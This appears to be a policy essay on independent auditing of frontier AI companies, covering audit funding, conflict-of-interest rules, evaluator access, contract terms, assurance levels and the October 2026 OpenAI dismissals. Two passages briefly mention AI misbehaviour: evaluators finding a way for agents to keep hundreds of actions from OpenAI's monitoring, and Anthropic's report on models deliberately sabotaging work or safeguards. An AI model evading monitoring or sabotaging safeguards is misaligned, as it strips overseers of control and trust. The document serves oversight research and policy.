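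Under Koivula and Tlaie's plan for a pooled fund, each leading company would pay in about 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Based on 2025 figures of $19 billion to $100 billion per company, each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. Payments would grow with the industry, so a company that invested $200 billion would pay $100 million. Someone outside the company would need to check its spending total, since the company could lower its payment by classing a data centre as general cloud infrastructure.

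The most valuable part of the plan is that the fund would choose the assessors as well as pay them. An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund, set minimum qualifications, rotate assessors who work with a single company and give assessors a protected way to report interference. The plan is much closer to the Gujarat package than pooling the money alone would be, though it includes no random rechecks.

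Assessors would then depend on the fund, which might become their only large customer. If its managers disliked one assessor's methods, that assessor could lose work at every company. The managers would depend on the companies, because contributions would be voluntary. If four companies contributed $25 million each and one threatened to leave after a harsh report, the fund could lose a quarter of its income. Multi-year commitments with staggered end dates would weaken the threat.

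A legislature could require companies to fund auditing through a levy, which would prevent them from withdrawing in protest. Brundage and colleagues think that even a small levy could pay for a substantial expansion of AI auditing. An industry body or an independent organisation could run it, but an independent organisation seems the better choice because companies would try to influence an industry body from within.

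A levy on revenue or investment would tie auditors' income to the growth of the companies they examine. If auditors advised pausing a major model and the industry shrank as a result, their budget would shrink too. A fixed annual budget, with each company's share adjusted to meet it, would mostly avoid this.

**Insurers.** Germany's technical inspection associations, known as TÜV, grew out of an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. Brundage and colleagues consider insurers natural clients for AI auditors, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. A discount for companies with good audits would also give Larkfield a reason to improve its safeguards.

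But an insurer's interest in accuracy is limited to the losses it would have to cover. If Larkfield's policy pays at most $500 million and a catastrophe causes $50 billion of damage, the insurer bears 1 per cent of the loss. It would still want to know how likely the catastrophe was, but it would have little reason to pay to find out how much worse it could get. Some insurers have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks altogether. Koivula and Tlaie add that AI disasters, unlike boiler explosions, could be global, and that insurance will work only if liability law makes clear who must pay for the harm.

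A regulator could pay reviewers from taxes or from a fund that it runs. Reviewers would then not rely on the company for payment, and the regulator could refuse to rehire a careless firm. But they would depend on annual budgets and on officials who may want a particular answer. For example, a government that has just bought the company's model for its hospitals may not welcome a report that the model is unsafe.

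Brundage and colleagues recommend more research before choosing a payment model, because the evidence on the alternatives is so limited. That caution is reasonable for a permanent law, but for the next few years, combining sources looks safer than relying on one. A reviewer with money from a levy, two foundations and an insurer can disappoint any one of them without risking all its funding.

### Paying for a review before any fund exists

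Larkfield can copy much of the Gujarat package without waiting for a law. It could pay three years of audit fees into an account controlled by an outside trustee, who would choose an auditor at random from the qualified firms. The price would have to cover the work, including the computing power for the tests. The trustee would release each instalment when the auditor delivered its report, whatever the conclusions, and would use part of the money to pay a second firm to repeat a randomly chosen fifth of the tests.

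Under this arrangement, the auditor can't win next year's contract by pleasing Larkfield. She could still hope for other work from the company, and Larkfield could still make her job difficult by delaying access. Larkfield could also end the arrangement after three years. If it had to announce that decision a year in advance, the auditor would have time to write one more report, knowing that criticism could no longer put the arrangement at risk.

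## Rules against conflicts of interest for AI auditors

An auditor assigned and paid by an outside trustee might still own shares in the AI company under audit, sell it advice or hope to work there. Conflict-of-interest rules either forbid such ties or make the auditor disclose them.

Accounting firms and medical journals have long had rules like these, and they can usually replace an expert whom a rule excludes. AI evaluation is a much smaller field. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman of Fathom says it has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, adds that evaluators with enough expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. Strict rules may therefore exclude some of the people who understand the models best.

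### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum is an association of twelve organisations, including SecureBio, that promotes independent evaluation of AI. In 2025 it published the standard AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The first of its 26 authors, Conrad Stosz of the evaluation group Transluce, now chairs the forum. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AEF-1, but about a dozen people, including Stosz and Brundage, worked on both, so Brundage and colleagues are partly recommending their own work.

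AEF-1 covers the conditions of a single evaluation. Evaluators should have enough access and time, choose their own methods, explain how they worked and protect sensitive material. Their pay must not depend on the results. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the main provisions on conflicts of interest. The company must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator", and the evaluator must have disclosed any potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. Evaluators publicly answer a checklist of questions based on AEF-1's conditions.

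SecureBio helped develop AEF-1 and follows it in every model assessment. METR has published AEF-1 checklists with its reports, and NPR found that several evaluation organisations had adopted the standard. Adoption is voluntary, and nobody enforces it. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five to test its Astra model, and SecureBio got four. SecureBio disclosed this and reduced the scope of its work, but OpenAI faced no penalty.

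| | AEF-1 | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fee that depends on the result | Forbidden | Forbidden, but they consider the ban insufficient |
| Shares in the company | Disclosure | None held directly by the lead auditor; disclosure by everyone else |
| Income from one client | Disclosure of financial dependence | No "material" dependence; percentage left open |
| Other services for the company | General duty to disclose conflicts | Strict boundary between auditing and consulting |
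| Moves between company and auditor | Question about current jobs only | Cooling-off periods in both directions |
| Where the public can find the ties | Checklist for each evaluation | Public register |

The rules in the right-hand column are stricter, but they describe a profession that doesn't exist yet. Small evaluators could adopt AEF-1 immediately. Bak-Coleman contrasts AEF-1's 19 pages with medical journal editors' one-page conflict-of-interest policy. This is slightly unfair, because much of AEF-1 covers other matters. His complaint that nearly all its 39 references are about AI is stronger, because other fields have already filled some of the gaps he finds in it.

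Later texts have added few binding rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter from researchers published in September, goes beyond disclosure and rules out some ownership and business ties. In Canada, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that evaluators at least flag potential conflicts. The EU's AI Office invited experts to a workshop in summer 2026 to help develop standards of independence, and has since presented a report on the discussion, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. That report could eventually matter most, because the EU's Code of Practice already requires independent evaluators but doesn't specify how much dependence is too much.

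### No fee that depends on the result

An auditor who earns more for a favourable conclusion has a reason to reach one. Banning such fees places almost no burden on the field. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others, but never accepts funding that depends on its findings.

A company can get around the ban by tying the fee to something the result affects. Suppose Larkfield pays 40 per cent of the fee when the auditor signs the contract and the rest "when the model ships". The contract does not mention her conclusion, but a critical report could delay the release and therefore most of her fee. A well-drafted ban would cover any payment whose amount or date depends on a release, a funding round or a sale of shares.

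### No shares for the lead auditor

Suppose a former Larkfield engineer owns $2 million of the company's shares and would earn $150,000 for leading its audit. If a critical report cut the share price by 10 per cent, she would lose $200,000, more than her fee.

Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members hold shares if they disclose them. They fear that excluding every shareholder would leave too few qualified people. Former employees of a private company often can't sell their shares at short notice, so a rule requiring them to sell first could keep them off audit teams for years.

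This compromise is weaker than Anthropic's rule for reviewers of its risk reports, which bars the whole reviewing team and its superiors from having a financial interest in Anthropic. Having a lead auditor who owns no shares in Larkfield does little good if the biologist who judges its virology test owns $2 million of them. A better compromise would bar anyone who writes or approves a conclusion from holding shares, but let shareholders explain records or run tests under supervision.

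An auditor can also hide a financial interest by transferring shares to someone else. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares to his sister, and argues that no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would reveal this. Many frontier companies are part of stock indices, so an auditor whose pension holds index funds may own a tiny stake in one without choosing to. Financial auditing already has guidance on indirect holdings that AI auditors could adapt.

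Shares in a competitor create the opposite bias, because their owner may profit if Larkfield has to delay a release. A competitor may also own part of the evaluator itself. In April 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, now one of OpenAI's four assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from the work because of it. Bak-Coleman notes that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

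When American heart specialists write treatment guidelines, their rules let a panel member with ties to the maker of a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. Similarly, an audit team could let a member with shares in a rival of the audited company contribute evidence but not vote on the affected findings.

### A cap on income from one client

An auditor who gets much of her income from one company depends on keeping it as a client. Other professions often consider a firm's independence threatened once one client provides 10 or 15 per cent of its annual fees. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may need to be higher for AI because there are so few frontier companies, but they do not propose a figure.

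Suppose an auditor earns $12 million a year, including $3 million, or 25 per cent, from Larkfield. To keep the contract under a 15 per cent cap, she would need a total income of $20 million, which means finding another $8 million of work from other clients. Under a 10 per cent cap, she would need a total of $30 million, or another $18 million of work.

She could instead charge Larkfield less. With $9 million from everyone else, she could accept about $1.6 million from Larkfield under the 15 per cent cap or $1 million under the 10 per cent cap. This would make her more independent, but the audit would be less thorough because its budget would fall to roughly half or a third of the original.

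An auditor that works only for frontier companies and charges them all the same fee needs at least seven clients to meet a 15 per cent cap, because one-seventh is 14.3 per cent and one-sixth is 16.7 per cent. It needs at least ten to meet a 10 per cent cap. It may need more if the fees are unequal. The last column below assumes that twelve companies, roughly the number with safety frameworks in late 2025, each hire one specialist auditor.

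| Cap | Income needed to accept $3 million from one client | Equal frontier clients needed | Specialist auditors that twelve companies could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $12 million | 4 | 3 |
| 15% | $20 million | 7 | 1 |
| 10% | $30 million | 10 | 1 |

Either of the stricter caps would therefore leave room for only one specialist firm, creating a monopoly. If only the six companies that signed the White House accord hired auditors, no specialist could meet either cap. Several specialists could comply if each company hired more than one auditor, or if the specialists also earned money elsewhere, for instance by testing AI products for hospitals and banks.

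Large accounting firms don't have this difficulty. Larkfield's $3 million would be only 0.01 per cent of revenue for a firm that takes in $30 billion. But the partner in charge of the audit might have no other major client, and her bonus could depend on keeping this one. A cap on the firm's income should therefore come with a rule that partners' pay doesn't depend on revenue from companies they audit.

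Companies could also support an auditor in ways that a cap on fees would not cover. Larkfield might pay through a subsidiary, offer free use of its models or encourage its investors to donate. METR takes no fees and so would meet any cap, but it has disclosed that free access to companies' products encourages it to stay on good terms with them. The cap should include gifts and free services at market prices, and treat related companies as one client.

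For now, a cap of 25 per cent on the share of an auditor's income that comes from any one client looks more sensible than the cap used in accounting, provided that auditors publish each client's share. Regulators could lower the cap as more companies buy audits. A client could still threaten to withdraw up to a quarter of an auditor's income, but a stricter cap would do little good if no specialist could meet it.

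### No consulting for the audited company

Consulting for a company she audits gives an auditor more income to lose, and it can also lead her to judge her own advice. If she helped Larkfield design its filter last year, reporting that the filter fails would mean criticising her own work. Financial regulators became especially wary of auditors who also consult for their clients after Arthur Andersen did both for Enron.

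An auditor can easily evade a narrow ban on advising the companies it audits by calling the advice "preparation for the audit", selling it through a sister company or waiting until the report is out. The rule therefore has to cover the whole corporate group and a period before and after the audit. Accenture's evaluation work at Anthropic would break such a rule because Accenture has a separate business selling Claude to companies. NPR found that the two companies' press releases about the evaluation did not address the potential conflict.

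The ban is expensive for small firms, which often do several kinds of work for the same few companies. An evaluator that has spent a year building biology tests with Larkfield knows Larkfield's models well, but it would have to choose between that work and the audit. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit firm could more easily stay under an income cap if it also did other work. But if that work were consulting for Larkfield's competitors, the firm would still depend on the AI industry.

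### Cooling-off periods in both directions

A cooling-off period is a set time that must pass before a person moves between an auditor and a company it audits. Someone who joins the auditor straight from Larkfield may still have friends at the company and may be asked to judge decisions she helped to make. Someone at the auditor who wants a job at Larkfield may write about the company too favorably before she moves.

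AEF-1's question on employment covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously work for" the company being evaluated or a direct competitor. An evaluator could leave an AI company on Friday, start assessing it on Monday and truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

Bak-Coleman gives examples from recent evaluations. One evaluator on METR's November review of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. A former OpenAI employee worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist did not list his recent job there. A researcher who had advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion later co-wrote Transluce's evaluation of GPT-4o, a model whose official documentation lists him as a contributor.

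These examples show that AEF-1's question is too narrow. AEF-1 could easily cover jobs, consulting and job offers over the past four years. None of the examples shows that a conflict changed a conclusion. The November review disagreed with Anthropic on an important point, and Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures, which told readers more than the checklist required.

Barring people who recently left AI companies from audits would exclude more experts than asking about their past work. Suppose ten people in the world can judge a virology test, and six of them left AI companies in the past two years, two from each of three companies. A two-year ban on auditing any frontier company would leave four. If the ban applied only to a person's former employer, eight would remain available for each of those companies, though four of the eight would have recently left a competitor.

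If even that is too strict, Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, under a lead auditor who has no such ties. At Larkfield, a former engineer could explain how the filter's logs work without deciding whether the filter is good enough. An audit firm could abuse this by appointing a lead without ties as a front while the subcontractor does all the work. Brundage and colleagues reply that a firm could use a front with or without conflict rules.

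It's harder to restrict moves from auditors to companies. California, where many AI companies have their headquarters, generally does not enforce contracts that stop people from taking a new job. American law on financial audits instead restricts the audit firm, which can't audit a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm in the past year. An AI company might abuse such a rule by hiring a strict lead auditor in order to disqualify her firm. A regulator could discourage this by choosing the replacement firm itself.

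Job talks between auditors and the company they are auditing need a separate rule, because a cooling-off period that starts when an auditor leaves comes too late to protect the report she has just written from bias. Auditors should immediately disclose any job approach from the company and leave the audit if they want to pursue it.

### Public disclosure and a signed report

Disclosure rules don't exclude any auditors, so they are the easiest for a small field to adopt. They let readers decide how far to trust a report, though they don't remove any bias. Brundage and colleagues propose a public register and also want auditors who depart from normal independence rules to explain why in a prominent place.

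METR has disclosed that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. The disclosure is unusually frank, but readers also need to know whether those people wrote the conclusions or only maintained the software. A more useful one would state each person's role and whether the tie is to the company under review, without naming the partner or friend.

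Vague wording is the easiest way to evade disclosure. For example, "Some team members have professional ties to the industry" could refer to a conference talk in 2019 or a job offer last week. Money that reaches an auditor through a donor is even harder to trace. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 does not require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies.

A signed report makes one person answerable for the conclusion. A lead auditor who doesn't have to sign can leave the difficult judgements to colleagues and later deny responsibility for them. Brundage and colleagues cite a study which found that requiring the lead partner's signature improved the results of British financial audits. They think signatures may also discourage the use of a front, since few people want to sign work they haven't checked.

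Some will sign anyway, so the signed statement should list who did each part of the work, what the signer checked and whether any team member disagreed. Biosecurity experts who don't want their names published could sign a confidential copy for the regulator while the lead auditor signs the public one.

### Accrediting auditors

Auditors have little to fear from signing a careless report unless somebody can punish them for it, and accreditation gives them a status they could lose. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, head of the AI audit firm BABL AI, says accreditation is the first piece of infrastructure he would build, because clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". His firm would presumably benefit from accreditation, but the problem is real, because an impressive career history doesn't show clients whether someone has ever carried out an audit.

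Brundage and colleagues propose a basic credential in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. Organisations could earn accreditation through their qualified staff and their quality-control systems. People without the credential could still do limited technical work. Brundage and colleagues also want to train academics, including graduate students, who have many of the necessary skills. This would increase the number of auditors and help with conflicts of interest, because every new auditor without ties to an AI company makes strict rules less burdensome for everyone else.

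Brundage and colleagues would have "the AI evaluation ecosystem" run the scheme, which would let existing evaluators decide who may compete with them. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the forum's members share funders and personnel. For example, one METR board member was previously a founding adviser at Transluce. Such overlaps are normal in a young field, but they are a good reason to have outsiders set the exam and hear complaints. Someone also has to keep checking for conflicts that arise after an auditor earns the credential.

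### A board to oversee the auditors

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit body for AI. It would set minimum standards, inspect audits, accredit auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. It would also fine auditors for serious violations or refer them to the authorities. A government would give final approval to its standards. The body could pay more than government salaries to help it recruit people whom AI companies also want.

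Inspectors could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, or check whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. At Larkfield, for instance, they could ask why an auditor left the head of safety's late signature out of a report. The inspectors would need to see confidential files, so they would have to follow the same security rules as the auditors.

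One objection is that standards take years to write, while AI changes in months. Auditors might also learn to satisfy the inspectors' checklist without finding the real dangers. Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping the goals general and revising the methods often. That would help the standards keep up with AI, but general goals are harder to enforce. An auditor told to "obtain sufficient evidence" can defend almost any amount, so the board would need to publish worked examples and update them quickly.

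Capture by AI companies, audit firms or a government is a more serious worry. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. Brundage and colleagues propose giving many of the board's seats to people from outside the AI and auditing industries, funding it from several sources and letting several governments appoint and remove its members. Involving several governments would make it harder for one to control the board, but they could disagree about which auditors to punish.

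The inspectors would come from the same small pool as the auditors and might later want jobs with them. The PCAOB has had this problem. Former and serving staff gave the accounting firm KPMG confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, and KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 over this and other misconduct. An AI board would need cooling-off periods for its own inspectors from the start, even though they would make recruitment harder.

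Heavy penalties might also deter good firms from auditing. Fathom points out that if a system passes an evaluation and later causes harm, nobody yet knows whether the evaluator, the developer or the company using the system is liable. A small firm might refuse to audit the most dangerous models because one lawsuit could ruin it. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. The board could define that practice, so an auditor who ignored its standards would lose both the protection and her accreditation.

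Creating such a board requires legislation. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund an independent watchdog that would publicly rate audits, including on whether they meet AEF-1. It would need some income that AI companies could not withdraw. The watchdog could not revoke licences, but it could give the same invented case file to several audit firms and publish their answers. If one firm called a late signature a material deviation and another left it out, insurers could take that into account before accepting either firm's reports.

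## Scope, access and the right to publish

Suppose a foundation pays for Larkfield's next review, and nobody on the reviewer's team owns shares in the company or wants a job there. Larkfield can still shape the report through the contract. It can limit the review to the filter, allow the reviewer only eight days, give her summaries instead of logs and insist on approving the text. Her published report may be accurate, but it will cover only what Larkfield was willing to show her.

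Brundage and colleagues write that companies usually grant access to non-public material under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. OpenAI is a partial exception, because in November 2025 it published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors.

### Scope, method and time

A company can limit a review to certain claims, models or dates. OpenAI did all three in its pilot with Apollo Research, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents at OpenAI, as thezvi reports, but its first assessment covers only one training run. If METR finds nothing alarming in that run, readers could easily mistake the result for a finding about OpenAI's models in general.

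The choice of method matters just as much. Larkfield might give its reviewer the 500 dangerous requests that its engineers used to build the filter. The filter would stop nearly all of them, because the engineers kept adjusting it until it did. A reviewer who writes her own requests learns how the filter handles ones it wasn't adjusted to stop. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to define their own measures and criteria instead of validating the ones a company has picked.

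The time allowed for testing is the easiest term of access to overlook. In their study of evaluator access, Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators may get no access before release, less than a week, or more than 20 business days. Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tester who discovers on the fourth day that her scoring script misreads answers can fix it and start again if she has a month, but can only add a caveat if she has five days.

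Findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw it automatically when those assumptions fail. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's agent monitoring system as it stood on 21 July 2026, while OpenAI was still expanding the system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs when they published in October.

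### Access to the model

The EU's Code of Practice calls for external evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels and match each to a phrase in the Code.

| Access level | What evaluators can do with the model | What they learn about it | When it might suit | Phrase in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal information | A minor update or a low-risk model | "Best practice" |
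| AL2, grey-box | Also see some internal signals | Substantial information | A significant jump in capability | "The state of the art" |
| AL3, white-box | Inspect the model's internals fully and retrain it | Comprehensive information | A step change, or a release that depends on the result | "More innovative" |

The matching is the researchers' own and does not bind the AI Office. The Code's wording allows any of the three levels, so a company could argue for the lowest in most cases.

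The internal signals at AL2 include the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who can only read answers has a 10 per cent chance of seeing it in 100 attempts, and needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance. A tester who can also see the probabilities can estimate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear.

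Unfortunately, someone who collects enough of these probabilities can also work out details of the model's size and architecture. Charnock and colleagues list other risks, such as an evaluator misusing a version of the model that refuses nothing, or carrying know-how from one company to another without meaning to. They think companies can probably manage these risks with precautions that other industries already use:

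- Evaluators can run their tools through an interface that never gives them the model's parameters.
- Their accounts can expire automatically.
- Companies can keep evaluators' own devices off the wireless network and escort visitors.
- Secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments, could let evaluators run tests without exposing the underlying data. They still cope poorly with very large computations.

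Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI system summarise files that outsiders may not read. A summary could leave out an important detail, so the auditor should be able to check a random sample of the summaries against the original files.

Security measures can unintentionally restrict a review. In the summer exercise at OpenAI, the two outside researchers used company laptops that never left the premises, which protected the code while still letting them see it. But they were also escorted on site, and few engineers will speak candidly to a visitor in front of an escort.

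### Access to documents

Even a reviewer who tests a model thoroughly relies on the company for background information. METR based its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on its own tests and partly on OpenAI's assertions on topics including the model's expected capabilities and the pressures on it during training. METR listed these assertions, so readers can see which parts of its conclusion would not hold if OpenAI had been mistaken.

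In the Apollo pilot, OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. That promise is hard to enforce, because Apollo cannot judge a document it has never seen. Courts address the same problem by making each side list the documents it withholds and give a reason for each. An AI company could give its reviewer a similar list and let her publish how many items were withheld for each type of reason.

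### What OpenAI's contract excerpts protect

The excerpts that OpenAI published are illustrative, so a particular assessor's contract may differ.

| Term | Whom it mainly protects | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors may use their work for research and non-commercial publication | Assessor | They can build on it after the contract ends |
| OpenAI must approve publications in writing | OpenAI | The excerpt gives no grounds for refusal and no deadline |
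| Outputs of unreleased models are confidential | OpenAI | Findings about a model may stay secret while only staff use it |
| The terms of the agreement are confidential | OpenAI | Assessors may need permission to describe their own restrictions |
| Confidentiality lapses after two years, except for trade secrets | Assessor | Old findings can eventually come out |
| Information that is public, already known or properly obtained elsewhere is exempt | Assessor | OpenAI cannot claim what it did not supply |
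| Assessors may disclose what a law or court requires | Both | They can obey a court order but must help OpenAI limit the disclosure |

The term on unreleased models restricts publication only if the model is still unreleased when the assessor wants to publish. If a tester found that a Larkfield model gave dangerous help with viruses and Larkfield released it anyway, this term would no longer prevent the tester from publishing the finding. If Larkfield kept the model for its own programmers, the finding would remain confidential, even though hundreds of people might be using the model every day.

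OpenAI says it reviews assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Those are fair reasons to ask for changes, but the excerpt does not restrict OpenAI to them. Judging by the published record, OpenAI has used this power fairly lightly. According to Sato, who commented on METR's behalf, METR redacted three kinds of material from its report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. The redactions did not affect METR's conclusions.

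A company's confidentiality rules can limit the evidence in a published review even when the conclusion stays the same. METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss method, had recommended clearer criteria for OpenAI's danger thresholds. To describe OpenAI's response, METR compared the published paper with an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it treats drafts as confidential, which left readers with less evidence of what OpenAI had changed on its reviewers' advice.

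METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lawyers can judge what is confidential, but checking facts is a job for engineers, and a communications department is there to protect the company's reputation.

A better contract would treat correction, redaction and approval separately. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. If the reviewer writes in her draft that the filter stopped 79 requests in 100 and the log records 97, Larkfield should be able to send her the log but not ask her to write "nearly all" instead. The reviewer would decide on each requested change and keep a record of them all.

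The contract should list the permitted categories of redaction in advance. Apollo's terms with OpenAI partly do this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency". METR and Redwood had no such right after their summer exercise. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report, agreed to publish only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it.

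A reviewer who has the right to publish may still have to wait. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for "responsible disclosure periods". A delay is reasonable while a company fixes a flaw that criminals could exploit, but the contract should set a limit. In computer security, 90 days is common.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, whereas access levels describe what an evaluator can examine.

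| Level | What a reader can conclude | What rests on the company's word | Feasible today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A particular system had certain properties when the auditor examined it | A great deal | Yes, as the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | The auditor has also assessed risk across the company | Less, because the auditor sees more internal material | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
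| AAL-3 | The conclusion covers the company's systems and processes with fewer assumptions | Little, but serious deception remains possible | No |
| AAL-4 | The company did not deceive the auditor about anything that matters | Almost nothing | No |

At AAL-1, an auditor might test the filter on a copy of the model that Larkfield supplies, and assume that customers get the same version. At AAL-2, she could check that assumption against the release records and with the engineers. At AAL-4, she would need to rule out that Larkfield was running a second, more dangerous model in an undisclosed data centre. Nobody can yet do that reliably, and Brundage and colleagues want governments, donors and companies to fund research and trials to make it possible.

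An evaluator can have excellent access and still provide little assurance. A specialist who can inspect every internal signal of one Larkfield model has the highest access level, but if she sees no records and meets no managers, she can say almost nothing about how the company makes decisions. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI generally, but that would be too low for an insurer deciding whether to cover Larkfield's conduct as a company.

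### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on sabotage risk, the danger that its models might deliberately undermine people's work or safeguards in ways that later contribute to a catastrophe. The report covered the models Anthropic had deployed by that summer, chiefly Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR reviewed an unredacted version and accepted the overall conclusion but disputed parts of the argument.

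A reader who accepts METR's judgement can believe Anthropic's conclusion without trusting all of its reasons. This matters for the next model, since a weak argument may have led to the right conclusion only because Opus 4 was not capable enough to do much harm.

Someone reading the public version cannot tell whether a blacked-out paragraph hides a security procedure or a failed test. METR had read both versions, so it could tell the public whether the redacted passages gave good reason to doubt the conclusion. But it was reviewing Anthropic's written case, so it could not vouch for anything Anthropic had left out of both versions.

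In its *Frontier Risk Report* the following spring, METR extended the practice to four companies. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies' redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions. This gives readers a standard statement to look for, but it covers only what mattered to METR, and an insurer might have cared about other redacted material.

For its deeper review of Anthropic's August 2026 report, METR made its own estimate from internal data and no longer had to start from the company's argument.

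### Why staff hold back from reviewers

An engineer at Larkfield who knows about the late signature has several reasons to keep quiet. She may have signed a confidentiality agreement and be unsure whether it covers a reviewer. She may like her manager. If only three people saw the message suggesting a Friday release, the company can easily guess who mentioned it. The reviewer will get an incomplete answer and may never know it.

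Rules meant to keep reports accurate can increase the risk to staff. When Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm an employee's statement so that Apollo can publish it, OpenAI learns that someone has raised the subject. Because OpenAI selected the employees Apollo may interview, it can narrow down who that was.

### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the incident.

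Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. On 1 September, The Information published an article claiming that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI looked for the source of the leak, and its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, whom METR had contracted to work on its investigation. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

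The three reject OpenAI's reasons. Korbak says a manager told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he wrote in a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the stated reason was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email, using access she had asked the company to remove almost a year earlier. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

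OpenAI says that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the company's further claims that each broke the rules more than once and that the misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also told reporters that it had not approved the use of Signal, though this was not the only reason for the firings. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders referred to a breach of trust beyond what the three had described, but did not say what it was.

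The published accounts do not show who is right. Nobody disputes that Korbak and Balesni used Signal, but OpenAI has not disclosed what information it believes the three mishandled, possibly for legal reasons. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to end its work with METR. That has not happened. In November, OpenAI announced METR as one of four assessors, although on narrow terms.

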